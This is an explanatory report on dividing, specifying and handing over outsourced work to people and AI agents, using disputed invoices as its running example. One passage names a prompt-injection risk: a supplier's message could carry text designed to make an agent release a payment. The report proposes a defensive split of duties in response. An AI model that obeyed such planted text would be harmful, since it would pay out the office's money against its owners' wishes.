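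Collective agreements have more precedent, but there is no better evidence that they lead experts to share what they know. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement prevents studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas. These agreements protect people from particular uses of AI but give them less than joint ownership of the model would, and they were not designed to test whether members share more.

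A job guarantee most directly addresses the fear of being replaced. When Song and colleagues asked which safeguard mattered most, several participants in the AI group wanted assurance that they would not be replaced. The model also implies that a binding promise would help, but neither result tests whether people share more once they have one. A guarantee might cost the accounts office less than it seems, because checking the agent's work and correcting its mistakes would still take about 67 hours a month, and only the clerk knows how to do it. The office could promise her that work in writing, along with other duties for the remaining hours, before asking her to explain the first invoice.

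## Dividing the work into parts

Once the accounts clerk has explained how she settles disputed invoices, the office has to decide whether to hand over the whole job to one recipient or divide it. Some parts may suit a cheap recipient, while others may need someone the office trusts with its money. But every division adds a handover, where knowledge can get lost.

A job divides well if it is modular, meaning that its parts need few facts or decisions from one another. When these dependencies are also stable, an interface can cover all of them, and people working on different parts hardly need to talk. For example, a payroll firm has to know how many hours each employee worked, but not how the managers drew up the rota.

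### Finding the dependencies

A simple way to find dependencies is to list the decisions in a job, the facts each decision needs, and where those facts come from. For disputed invoices, the list might look like this:

| Decision | Facts it needs | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which order does the invoice belong to? | Supplier, items, order number | The invoice and the order system |
| 2. What did the supplier deliver? | The right order, the delivery record | Decision 1, the warehouse |
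| 3. Why do the figures differ? | Quantities, agreed prices, the supplier's explanation | Decisions 1 and 2, the contract, the reply to decision 5 |
| 4. Should the office pay, query or wait? | The reason for the difference, how much the office needs the supplier | Decision 3, the purchasing team |
| 5. What should the office ask the supplier? | The suspected reason, what the office would accept | Decisions 3 and 4 |
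| 6. Which department should bear the cost? | The right order, the current department codes | Decision 1, the finance manual |

Decisions 3, 4 and 5 form a loop, because the suspected reason determines what the office asks the supplier, and the supplier's answer may change the suspected reason. The same recipient should therefore make all three. Decisions 1 and 2 rarely depend on the results of the loop, and decision 6 requires only the order and the codes, so the office could give decisions 1, 2 and 6 to someone else.

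The interface between decisions 2 and 3 could be a short form listing the order number, the quantities ordered and delivered, the agreed prices, and any other order that might match. Without the last item, a recipient checking an invoice that merges two orders would see only one of the orders and could not explain why the invoice differs from it.

The office can compare possible cuts by estimating how often work would have to go back across each one. Suppose 40 of the month's 800 disputes turn out to involve the wrong order, and a supplier's reply changes the suspected reason in 200. If each return takes 5 minutes, returns would take about 3 hours a month with a cut after decision 2, and about 17 with a cut between decisions 3 and 4. Each cut also adds a handover to every case, which at one minute per case takes another 13 hours a month, a sizeable part of the 93 hours the office hoped to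 save.

A list like this includes only the dependencies somebody knows about. It would probably omit unwritten conventions like the ones the coding agents missed. Such omissions tend to show up late, when somebody puts the parts back together. Herbsleb and Grinter's *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code*, a case study of a software project spread across several places, found that this integration was the hardest part of the project. The office can find some hidden dependencies in advance by looking for past disputes where a change in one step forced the clerk to redo another.

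### When dividing the work makes it worse

Mani, Srikanth and Bharadwaj (2014), in *Efficacy of R&D work in offshore captive centers*, surveyed 132 research and development centres in India to test whether modularity is as clearly beneficial as offshoring managers often assume. Multinational companies owned the centres, so conflicts of interest between client and recipient were less likely to explain poor results. In each centre, a manager answered questions about one major project and rated how well it met its targets for cost, quality and technical performance, and how much it contributed to the company.

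The managers also rated how much effort had gone into modularising the work, for example by writing standard procedures or reducing the need for contact with other sites. A separate set of questions covered how much the sites shared six kinds of information, including designs, schedules and detailed costs. Finally, the managers rated how routine, analysable and familiar the task was. A routine task brings few surprises, an analysable task has documented procedures, and a familiar task needs only skills that the centre already has. A late-stage clinical trial, for instance, is routine and analysable but unfamiliar to a centre that has never tested that class of drug.

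The table below applies the study's regression results to projects that depended heavily on other sites. It shows how much higher or lower a project scored on a standardised measure of performance with one standard deviation more of each approach. The rows compare tasks one standard deviation above and below average on each quality.

| Kind of task | More effort on modularising | More information sharing |
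|---|---|---|
| Routine | +0.51 | +0.61 |
| Not routine | −0.75 | +0.25 |
| Analysable | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Not analysable | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Familiar | −0.10 | +0.71 |
| Unfamiliar | −0.20 | +1.29 |

Modularising was associated with better performance when tasks were routine or analysable, and with worse performance when they were not. Mani and colleagues also conclude that modularising is ineffective for unfamiliar tasks, but their evidence that familiarity matters is weak. More modularising was associated with slightly lower performance whether or not the centre knew the work, and the difference between the two cases was not statistically significant. Even the "familiar" projects in this sample were probably fairly new to the centres.

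Sharing information was associated with better performance for every kind of task. The association was significantly stronger for unfamiliar tasks, but it did not differ significantly between routine and non-routine tasks or between analysable and non-analysable ones.

The harm probably occurs because an interface covers only the interactions its designer foresaw. When something unexpected happens, the teams may need to exchange information that the interface doesn't include, and they may not notice this need until late in the project.

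The survey can't establish that modularising caused the poor results. It measured effort rather than success, and the centres put the most effort into modularising work that was unfamiliar and closely tied to other sites, which was probably difficult anyway. The managers were also rating their own projects. But a smaller study points the same way. *Task equivocality and process modularity in R&D offshore collaboration projects* (Patel, Parida and colleagues, 2018) examined 86 projects that a European firm ran with Indian partners. Modular processes were associated with fewer conflicting interpretations of the task only when combined with more exchange of knowledge or more experience of offshore collaboration.

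These results suggest that the accounts office would do better to split up predictable disputes, such as those over a known supplier's freight, but give an unusual dispute whole to one recipient, who can ask questions about it.

### Coordinating through shared context

People who depend on each other's work can sometimes coordinate without a complete interface or constant conversation. Srikanth and Puranam (2011), in *Integrating distributed work*, used surveys of 126 offshored business processes to identify a third approach, which they call tacit coordination. People far apart fit their work together without discussing it because they share background knowledge or can see each other's work in progress. The shared knowledge need not be tacit in Polanyi's sense and could be a written coding standard that everybody follows.

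The survey found that offshored processes could perform worse when they depended on processes at home, and that investing in coordination reduced the damage. An earlier version of the paper adds that firms may be investing too little in shared knowledge.

*The Firm as a Coordination System* (Srikanth and Puranam, 2014) compares work within one firm and between firms, using interviews with 32 managers about 60 software projects. Managers tried to modularise the code in every project, but changing requirements and unexpected dependencies usually prevented them from relying on modularity alone. Of the 22 projects in which one firm's staff worked at several sites, 18 relied mainly on tacit coordination. Staff used the same procedures at every site, or shared tools that showed each site the latest changes to the code.

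A lack of common procedures caused trouble even within a single firm. Programmers in the United States and Brazil kept misunderstanding each other until a new manager brought some of the Brazilians over to agree on a process, then made sure the Americans followed it.

Among 20 projects that involved several firms as well as several sites, only one relied mainly on tacit coordination, and most of the client's staff on that project had previously worked for the provider. In the other 19, employees of the different firms worked together in one place and talked face to face. Firms could create common procedures, but this was expensive and took four months on one project. Within a firm, a manager could settle a disagreement by choosing a method, but nobody had that authority over both firms. The researchers did not choose a representative sample, so these proportions may not hold across the industry.

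Puranam goes further in London Business School's *Why coordination not knowledge transfer is the key to successful offshoring*, saying that coordination mattered more to success than the initial transfer of knowledge, and that there are few limits on what companies can send abroad. His point about coordination is a useful warning to a client that plans to write a long manual and then leave the recipient alone. But his view that there are few limits seems too optimistic given the carmaker's experience with simulation tasks.

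The accounts office could coordinate tacitly by keeping one log of all open disputes. If whoever releases payments can see that a supplier has promised a credit note, nobody needs to ask them to wait.

### Matching the parts to an own centre or an outside firm

If outside firms find it harder to share procedures and tools, it makes sense to send them the parts that need the least coordination, and companies seem to do this to some extent. In *Disintegration, Modularity and entry mode choice*, Elia, Massini and Narula (2019) analysed 486 offshoring moves, of which 275 went to outside providers, 195 to the companies' own centres and 16 to partnerships. Managers had rated, from 1 to 5, the risk of losing synergy with the rest of the company by moving an activity, and the researchers treated a low risk as a sign of modularity.

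The average risk was 2.50 for outsourced activities and 2.81 for those in the companies' own centres. The difference is small, but the pattern persisted after controlling for factors such as company size, country and business function. When the researchers split the sample, it appeared only among companies that had offshored before, and only when those companies moved discrete tasks instead of an entire process.

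The study shows what companies chose, not whether the choices worked. Elia and colleagues advise companies to modularise their work before outsourcing it, but the Indian research centres suggest that this is good advice mainly for routine or analysable work. (Clients sometimes also split work between providers to limit opportunism, which is a separate reason from how well the work divides.)

### Fixed workflows for paid crowds

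Online crowd work is an extreme test of modularity, because the workers may never have met and have little shared context. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, by Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, describes software that assembled and managed teams of paid experts, giving each team a sequence of linked tasks with defined handovers.

In one small experiment, following a planned sequence saved a lot of time. The six teams were made up of 22 experts in interface design, user research and web development. Retelny reports that teams with a planned workflow took an average of 13 hours and 2 minutes, while teams that managed themselves took 23 hours and 47 minutes. The slowest planned team took less time than the fastest self-managed one.

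A team can efficiently follow a plan that no longer suits the project. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine found that workflows helped crowd teams coordinate but often stopped them from adapting their plans as they learned more. They argued that fixed workflows may never handle complex work well, because it needs plans that can change.

A later design, the "flash organisation", tried to fix this. Its temporary teams could change their tasks and goals as a project went on, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers develop crowdsourcing software to convene rapid, on-demand 'flash organizations'*. They borrowed defined roles from film crews and emergency teams. Such roles are another form of tacit coordination, in which a director or a firefighter knows roughly what to do without knowing their colleagues.

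Developers of AI systems have adopted the same methods. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers to relate crowd workflows to "chains", in which one call to a language model passes its output to the next. For example, both can use redundancy, giving the same task to several workers or model calls to get more varied answers.

### One AI agent or several

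A client could also imitate a human department by giving each agent a role. Whether this helps depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team:

| Task | Result for several agents compared with one |
|---|---|
| Structured financial reasoning | The largest improvement, with a central coordinator |
| Web navigation | 9.2% better when agents coordinated without a central one |
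| Planning where each step limits the next | 39% to 70% worse in every arrangement |

Several agents can search different websites at once, but a plan is hard to divide because each choice affects what is possible later. The agents also had a fixed computing budget, so coordinating left them less capacity for the task itself. This overhead also hurt work that required many tools, such as a business workflow with 16.

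Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could do more than 45% of a task correctly. If one agent settled 90% of the office's disputes correctly, as the earlier calculation assumed, this result would count strongly against using a team. The 45% threshold is a statistical pattern in the tasks tested and may not apply exactly to invoices or to newer models. If it holds, extra agents will help with fewer jobs as single agents improve.

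Part of the overhead comes from the number of possible conversations between agents. If every agent talks to every other, a team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 of them, so three agents have 3 and ten have 45. If one of the ten coordinates and the others talk only to it, there are 9. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) refers in its title to Fred Brooks's argument that adding people to a late software project makes it later. It found that agents' efficiency did not change linearly as teams grew, and that structured coordination gave a better balance of quality, cost and speed than existing multi-agent systems.

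### What still needs dividing

People often divide work because no one has the time or training to do all of it. That reason applies less to an AI agent that can read a contract, compare deliveries and write to a supplier in the same session. If the agent can keep track of the whole dispute, splitting up these steps would mostly create more room for misunderstanding.

The 800 disputes and all their documents may be too much text for the agent to take in at once. But the office can divide the work by case instead of by step. A fresh copy of the agent could handle each dispute from the first document to the final recommendation, using the same instructions every time. Few facts need to pass between disputes, so this requires much less handing over of information than splitting a single decision partway through. The main exceptions are patterns across cases, such as a duplicate invoice or a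 supplier that adds $14 to every bill. The office would need to check the shared log separately to find these.

Limiting access is another reason to divide the work, even if one agent could do all of it. In an interview with Mani and colleagues, a manager at a drug company's Indian centre described a team that sent research reports to other centres in a standard format but could not see how the company used them in developing drugs. An agent that reads suppliers' messages should not be able to release payments, because a message could contain text designed to make the agent pay. The office could let the agent recommend a payment and have someone else release it. This adds a handover but limits what a mistaken or manipulated agent can do.

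Checking the work should also be separate from doing it. An agent that has misread a delivery record may repeat the mistake when it reviews its own decision. A second agent could repeat it too if it sees only the first one's summary, so it should also see the original invoice, order and delivery record.

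## Writing the specification

Once the accounts office has divided the work, each recipient needs written instructions. The office already has the clerk's rules, her reasons for them and a file of settled disputes. It has to decide how much of this a newcomer needs, and in what form.

### The parts of a specification

A usable specification generally has eight parts, and each guards against a different mistake.

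| Part | Mistake it prevents | For disputed invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Settling an unforeseen case in a way that defeats the point of the job | Pay what the office owes, without losing scarce suppliers |
| Inputs | Working from the wrong record, or guessing at a missing one | The invoice, order, delivery record and contract, and which one prevails if they disagree |
| Steps or decision rules | Treating similar cases differently | When to pay, query or wait |
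| Known exceptions | Applying a good rule where its reason fails | Delivery charges that the contract allows |
| Worked examples, good and bad | Misreading a sentence that seemed clear to its writer | One delivery charge to pay and one to query |
| Limits of authority | Committing the client to something it did not agree to | Recommend payments, but never release them or accept a new price |
| When to stop and ask | Guessing | No contract on file |
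| How the client will judge the result | Working towards something else, such as speed | The right amount and a reason the clerk can follow, which she checks on a random sample |

People usually write down the steps but often forget the limits. Bakal cites a study of 2,303 instruction files for coding agents, of which only 14.5% set any limits on security or governance. A missing limit is easy to overlook because it does no harm until a recipient goes too far.

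Stating the purpose of the work in a specification is useful because no set of rules covers every case. Zigler (2026), in *Mise en Place for Agentic Coding*, argues that agents who know the reasons behind a design can make small decisions without coming back to ask. He also recommends stating what to leave out, since a recipient otherwise cannot tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

A specification can go wrong when it leaves out inputs that seem too obvious to mention. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one task was to convert medical laboratory results to common units. The published skill that seemed most relevant worked only if the user already knew which units the results were in. The agent had to work out the units itself, which was a large part of the job.

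Examples can mislead, because a reader may copy details that the writer never meant as instructions. In one *SWE-Skills-Bench* task, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write four files and save them in a particular folder. Without a skill, it passed all 16 checks. With a skill that included a very similar template, it saved the files in the template's folder and failed 14 of the checks. A second example with a different folder might have shown that the location could vary. The writer can also mark the details that matter, as the Mexican engineer did with his arrows.

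### One invoice rule, written twice

Suppose the clerk's notes contain this rule:

> Use judgment on price differences.

That is enough for her, because she has the judgment. A newcomer would have to guess what counts as a large difference, and an agent that starts afresh each time might guess differently from one invoice to the next. A fuller version could read:

> - Threshold: If the invoice is less than $15 above the order, recommend payment and record the difference. If it is $15 or more above, ask the buyer whether they agreed to the higher price. If so, recommend payment; if not, query the supplier.
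> - Reason: A query takes a clerk about 12 minutes, which costs roughly as much as the office would recover on a small difference.
> - Exception: If the whole difference is a delivery charge and the contract price excludes delivery, recommend payment.
> - Example: The order is for $640 and the invoice is for $671, including $31 for delivery. If the contract price excludes delivery, recommend payment. If it includes delivery, query the $31.
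> - Stopping rule: Pass the case to the clerk if you cannot find the contract, or if the supplier has charged up to $15 too much on three invoices in the past month.

The stopping rule deals with a supplier who has noticed that nobody questions an extra $14. Including the reason for the $15 threshold helps people see when to change it. Having an agent write the queries would save most of the 12 minutes, so $15 would probably be too high, but someone who knew only the number would have no reason to reconsider it.

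The longer rule still has gaps, such as invoices in another currency. The office can find some of the others by testing the rule on the 50 disputes it has already examined. The rule handles the eight small overcharges and the two higher prices that the clerk had settled by phoning the buyer. But it fails on the five invoices from the supplier that always sends a credit note late, because the recipient would query a difference that the credit note was about to correct. The rule therefore needs another exception, which nobody would have thought of by rereading the text.

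### Prescribing the method or the outcome

A client can prescribe the method (the steps to follow) or the outcome (what the finished work must be like), and most specifications do some of each. The invoice rule, for example, prescribes a method where it requires the recipient to go to the buyer before the supplier.

Prescribing the method makes most sense when the client can't easily judge the result, as in insurance underwriting, but can check that the recipient followed the rules. It is also right when the method itself is required, as when an auditor expects two people to approve a payment, or when the recipient would otherwise skip something important.

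On ten tasks in *SWE-Skills-Bench* that involved a particular testing tool, GPT-5.4-mini installed the tool and ran the tests in only four. With a skill that set out the procedure, it did so in all ten, and its average score rose by 41 points. Three other combinations of model and agent software already installed the tool nearly every time, and the skill gave them no consistent benefit.

Prescribing the outcome is better when the client can easily check the result and the best method varies with the case or the recipient. Cheng and colleagues describe an exam-timetabling task that allowed any method, although the accompanying skills favoured integer programming, an exact but demanding mathematical technique. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all three attempts without the skills but ran out of time on all three with them. In one of the attempts that timed out, it corrected a mistake in its mathematical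 setup, then spent the rest of its time debugging the search. GPT-5.5 passed every attempt with the same skills, and when its solver also broke down in one of them, it switched to a simpler method.

Cheng and colleagues tested the same skills with nine combinations of model and agent software, and on 32 of the 87 tasks the skills helped some combinations and hurt others. A client that has refined a method with one model therefore can't assume that the method will work with the next.

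A sensible compromise is to fix the outcome, recommend a method, and say when to abandon that method. *SkillsBench* proposes that every skill state where its method applies, roughly what resources it takes to run, and a lighter alternative. Cheng and colleagues similarly advise letting agents adapt the procedure as long as they keep to the task's requirements. The main danger of prescribing only an outcome is that the recipient may meet the client's measure without doing the job properly.

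### What models fill in for themselves

Few people write all eight parts when they ask an AI model for something, and the model often does well anyway. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured this using prompts (the written instructions a model receives) for three tasks: explaining computer code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions.

For each task, the researchers collected possible requirements from published prompts, from a model's suggestions of what might go wrong, and from mistakes in other models' answers. Three people marked the ones they considered important, and the final list had 20 for each task, such as that a travel adviser should warn about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, in rotation, so that every requirement appeared equally often. The researchers then checked the answers against all 20, using short programs for some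 requirements and an AI model for the rest. The model agreed with human checkers 95.6% of the time.

On average, leaving a requirement out made the answers 22.6 percentage points less likely to meet it. But in 41.1% of cases, the model guessed the unstated requirement, which Yang and colleagues define as meeting it at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements and only 22.9% for requirements that apply only in some situations. If the same holds for invoices, the office should spend less time describing a report's layout and more time describing exceptions.

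Developers don't seem good at telling which requirements they need to state. The models guessed 65.2% of the requirements from developers' published prompts, so much of that text was probably unnecessary.

Relying on guesses is risky, however, because they are unstable. Yang and colleagues say that underspecified prompts are twice as likely to get worse when the model or prompt changes. This claim combines two results. Across different prompts, the success rate on a requirement varied more than twice as much if it was unstated. Across successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, success fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly double the proportion for stated ones. One update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to produce answers that were easy to skim. Large falls were uncommon, but a client would have little warning of them.

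Stating every requirement in one prompt didn't work reliably either. Models met 98.7% of requirements given one at a time. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%, so GPT-4o missed about three in a typical answer. Some requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim while following other rules about its format. Models also met some requirements less often without any obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's success rate at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 percentage points.

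Yang and colleagues' remedy is to search automatically for a better prompt, using the success rate on every requirement as a guide. They tried two ways of doing this with Llama 3.3 and prompts that stated 19 requirements:

- One method rewrites the prompt, tests the result and tries again. It tended to put requirements in a more logical order and merge those that overlapped, and it raised the average success rate by 5.8 points.
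- The other method leaves the wording alone and decides which requirements to state. With 19 requirements there are 524,288 possible combinations, so it tests a few and uses the results to choose which to try next. It gained 3.8 points and made the prompts more than 40% shorter.

The paper reports that these gains average 4.8%, but both methods raised the score for travel advice by less than one point. Two existing tools for improving prompts, which had no feedback on individual requirements, helped on two of the tasks and slightly lowered the score on travel advice.

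The shorter prompts suggest that the accounts office should keep two documents, a full list of what it wants, for checking the agent's work, and a set of instructions containing only what the agent needs to be told. When the office switches models, it can check the results against the full list and add to the instructions any requirements the new model doesn't meet unprompted.

### Training people to state requirements

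Software can supply some of the context missing from a request by drawing on what surrounds it. *Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* describes a tool that did this for short requests to change code, and made the changes correct 27% more often. The tool could not supply a preference that exists only in the client's head.

In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues tested whether people can learn to state such requirements. They randomly assigned 30 novices to one of two kinds of training. One group practised writing prompts for applications such as a travel adviser and received automatic feedback on requirements they had omitted or left unclear. The other group received conventional prompt training, which tends to emphasise tricks such as giving the model a role or telling it to think step by step.

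Scores rose by 20% in the group that practised stating requirements and by 1% in the other group. An automatic prompt improver helped but did not close the gap. People who stated requirements better also got better results from the model. The newer o3-mini followed the stated requirements more closely than GPT-4o did, so stating them was no less useful with a better model.

The trial was small, and the feedback came from comparing each prompt with a list of requirements the researchers already had. The accounts office has no such list until somebody interviews the clerk and goes through her records. The training would probably help the person who then writes the instructions, but it can't replace that earlier work.

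### Formats for AI agents

Three formats have become common for giving instructions to AI agents. They differ mainly in how widely the instructions apply:

- An agent skill covers one kind of task, and the agent loads it only when needed. The office's rules for price differences would fit here.
- A repository instruction file covers one software project, and the agent normally receives it at the start of every session. The usual names are AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Such a file typically gives an overview of the project, the commands for building and testing it, and its coding style. An accounts office could use a similar file for facts that affect all its work, such as who may approve payments.
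- Specification-driven development covers one piece of work. The client and the agent first write a structured specification, which then governs everything the agent does. GitHub's Spec Kit is a set of tools for this. It would suit a one-off job such as merging two lists of suppliers.

Instruction files have spread quickly. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) reports that, according to the format's website, more than 60,000 public projects have one.

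There is much less evidence on specification-driven development. Zigler used a related method at a five-hour programming contest in January 2026. Most teams began coding within 15 minutes, but he spent about two hours preparing. He wrote ten planning documents totaling 9,386 words, which included his views on teaching, and divided the work into 64 small tasks. Four agents then built an educational website in about three hours. The later bugs were minor, and he never had to change the basic design. This is encouraging, but Zigler has worked in both teaching and software, and he had no comparison group, so the preparation may not fully explain the result.

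### Whether the formats help

Tests of skills and instruction files seem to contradict each other. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested project files, as Gloaguen and colleagues did. In 288 runs, two agents worked on real programming tasks with and without the files that the projects' developers had written.

| Test | What the agents received | Change in success, in percentage points |
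|---|---|---|
| *SkillsBench* | Skills chosen by experts, for many kinds of work | +16.6 |
| *SWE-Skills-Bench* | Public skills for programming | +0.3 |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Project files that developers wrote | +2.4, not statistically significant |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Project files that AI models wrote | −0.5 and −2, not statistically significant |
| Khatri, Claude Code | Project files that developers wrote | +2.2, not statistically significant |
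| Khatri, Codex | Project files that developers wrote | −2.0, not statistically significant |

Gloaguen and colleagues found no reliable benefit from such files. Bakal cites them as showing that the files reduce success, but the table doesn't support a claim that strong.

Much of the disagreement would be explained if written instructions help only when they contain something the agent lacks. The projects in SkillsBench often call for specialist procedures, and the gain in natural science was 28.8 points, more than twice the gain in software engineering. The skills in SWE-Skills-Bench mostly cover common programming practice. Each task was designed to exercise a particular skill, so the skills were relevant, but in 69% of comparisons the agent got the same score with the skill as without it.

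SkillsBench rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. This is reasonable if the aim is to compare agents, but it means a client should expect an ordinary skill to add less than 16.6 points on an ordinary task.

Cheng and colleagues report that on 23 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 36.2% of the time with no skill, 42.0% with the most relevant skill from a public marketplace, and 49.3% with the skill that came with the task. The much weaker Qwen3.5-27B did slightly worse with the marketplace skill (14.5%) than with none (17.4%). Choosing skills by whether they covered each operation in the task, and not just its subject, improved the results by about 4 to 6 points.

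Even these agents received a skill someone had picked for the task. In everyday use, an agent must choose from the skills its owner has installed, and it may have notes from earlier work. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) describes a test of these conditions but has not yet reported results.

In his study of project files, Khatri examined the attempts that came closest to succeeding and concluded that the agents failed because they lacked engineering skill. In one case, the program needed to renew a user's login before it expired, but the agent wrote code that only tried again after a failure. A file about the project's conventions would not have prevented that. The study is small, though, and he estimates that it had about a 40% chance of missing even a 30-point effect.

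Notes on a project's unwritten conventions helped much more in the PRAXIS experiments, probably because the agent wrote them after making a mistake, so each note recorded a fact the agent had needed. A developer writing a general introduction to a project has to guess what an agent will get wrong.

The test results on efficiency also conflict. Gloaguen and colleagues found that files written by AI models raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23%, largely because the agents followed the files' instructions and did more testing and exploring. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that agents with a file took about 20% less time and produced about 20% less text.

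One of Khatri's projects suggests how both could be true. Its file warned that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt. With the file, it averaged 2.4 runs and finished 23% sooner. On a project with nothing similar to warn about, a file made it slightly slower. The samples are small, but they fit the idea that specific warnings save work and general advice to be thorough adds to it.

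### How long the instructions should be

More detail helps with the cases it covers, but it makes the other instructions harder to follow. In Yang and colleagues' figures for GPT-4o, going from one requirement to 19 lowered the average success rate by 13.7 points, or about 0.76 points for each requirement added. If the decline is steady, adding the 19th requirement lowers the success rates of the other 18 by a combined total of roughly 14 points. If all requirements also matter equally, the 19th is worth stating only if that makes the model at least 14 points more likely to meet it. A requirement that the model already meets 98% of the time can improve by at most two points, so stating it isn't worthwhile by this estimate.

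Some requirements matter more than others. A rule that prevents one fraudulent payment a year may be worth keeping even if it makes hundreds of reports slightly less tidy. Where possible, the office should enforce such a rule in software instead of relying on the text. Bakal recommends including small programs in a skill to check the work, and the payment system could refuse any payment above the agent's limit.

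GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models can probably follow longer lists. The 2026 tests don't show where their limit lies, but they still give little support for long instructions. SkillsBench compared tasks according to the length of their skills:

| Length of the skills | Gain in success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Compact | 19.0 |
| Standard | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive | 0.7 |

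These are different tasks, so the longest skills may have been paired with tasks where skills help less. Gloaguen and colleagues found that a project file's length had no significant effect. But the longest developer-written file in their test was only about 2,000 words, so the result is weak evidence about a 50-page manual.

The typical failure does seem to have changed. The models that Yang and colleagues tested often overlooked instructions, whereas the agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested usually followed them. Those agents used one programming tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. Several of the worst results in 2026 came from agents that followed a skill too closely, such as the one that put its files in the template's folder. A newer model may therefore be more likely to act on a sentence that should not be in the specification.

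The specification should say which instruction takes precedence when two conflict. The office could state that the contract overrides the general rules, and that a direct request from the clerk overrides both, except on limits of authority. It should also delete the rules that new ones replace. A human contractor who finds two thresholds for the same difference will probably ask which is current, but an AI agent may apply one of them without asking.

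The length of a specification also affects a human and an agent differently. A contractor's clerk reads a manual once and then mostly works from memory, but an agent that handles each dispute separately reads its instructions 800 times a month, and an unnecessary paragraph could distract it each time. However, the office can easily test a paragraph by running the 50 settled disputes several times with and without it. If the decisions don't change, the paragraph can probably go, unless it covers something too rare to appear among the 50 cases.

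## Handing over, answering questions and revising

Even a good specification leaves the recipient with questions, so clients usually hand work over in stages and keep their own experts available until the recipient can manage alone. The outsourcing industry calls this period the transition. Beulen, Tiwari and van Heck (2011) report in *Understanding transition performance during offshore IT outsourcing* that it takes two to three months on average and costs between 2% and 15% of the deal's total first-year cost.

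### The stages of a handover

The names vary, but a careful transition usually has four stages:

| Stage | Aim | Sign that it is not complete |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | The recipient watches the client's experts do real cases and learns what the work involves | The recipient can't explain the work back to the expert without being corrected |
| Supervised practice | The recipient does real cases, and an expert checks each one before it takes effect | The expert is still correcting the same kinds of mistake |
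| Running side by side | Both do the same work, so the client can compare results at full volume | The results differ and nobody can say why |
| Release | The recipient works alone, and the client checks samples | The recipient keeps phoning the former experts, or the client's staff quietly redo the work |

Opsio, a cloud services company, recommends running both operations side by side because either team can then take over if the other fails. This stage is the easiest to cut, since the client pays for everything twice. If the accounts office hired a contractor to settle its disputed invoices, a month of overlap would add the contractor's fee to the pay for the clerk's usual 160 hours. An AI agent would add little cost, so the office could afford to continue the overlap through the end of the financial year, when unusual cases are most likely.

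### How a Dutch bank handed over its systems

*Coordinating Expertise Across Knowledge Boundaries in Offshore-Outsourcing Projects* (Kotlarsky, Scarbrough and Oshri, 2014) is a close study of one large transition. In late 2005 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO announced a €1.8 billion deal with five suppliers. One of them, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), had about three months to learn to support hundreds of the bank's software applications from Mumbai.

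TCS placed specialists in Amsterdam and paired them with colleagues in India. One of them, Sreekrishna, read the bank's documents and then questioned its expert, who had more than 20 years' experience. TCS staff led these sessions because, as one manager said, the bank's experts did not know where to start. Sreekrishna wrote up what he learned on a standard TCS form, which the expert checked and approved. He also added his own warning because one application reminded him of an earlier client's system, in which missing dates of birth had caused faults, and he suspected the bank would have the same trouble.

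His colleague Shilpa, in Mumbai, compared this account with the program and sent him queries until she had none left. The bank then tested her understanding in a "play-back" session, in which she explained the applications to its expert by video. Next, the expert tested the pair with "dummy incidents", mostly faults the bank had dealt with before, and they had to find the cause. TCS then handled real incidents while the bank's staff watched, and the transition ended when the staff were confident that TCS no longer needed them.

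Applications that often broke down were easier to hand over than reliable ones, because the bank had kept their documents up to date and its experts remembered how they worked. One of the pair's applications had been so stable that its documents were out of date and the expert had little to add. When two colleagues traced a fault to it, neither the documents nor the code showed the cause. Sreekrishna and Shilpa looked up which technology the application used, found a TCS specialist in it outside the project, and solved the problem with the specialist's help.

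Kotlarsky and colleagues use this episode to distinguish codifying knowledge, which means writing down how an application works, from codifying "the knower", which means recording who knows about it. TCS's records showed who had written each document, who had changed each piece of code, and which two people, one in Amsterdam and one in Mumbai, were responsible for each application.

The documents were usually enough for routine work and familiar faults. Less structured problems raise questions that the writer did not foresee, and somebody has to work out a new answer. The most useful thing in the document may then be the name of someone to ask. General directories of staff skills seem to work less well. Kotlarsky and colleagues cite a manager at Volvo who had such a directory but still had to ask someone who knew the employees. TCS's records were more useful because they tied each person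 to a particular application. Their users could go straight to someone who could answer, whereas the carmaker's coordinators often had to pass questions on.

This account covers one project, and only three of the 52 people interviewed worked for the bank, so it may be too favourable to TCS. But recording names takes little effort. The accounts office could name a person beside each rule in its specification, such as the clerk for freight charges and the head of purchasing for scarce suppliers. An agent that met an unforeseen case would then at least have someone to ask.

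### Whether AI agents ask

An agent has to notice a gap before it can ask about it. Researchers test this by removing information from a complete task and giving the agent a simulated client who has the missing details.

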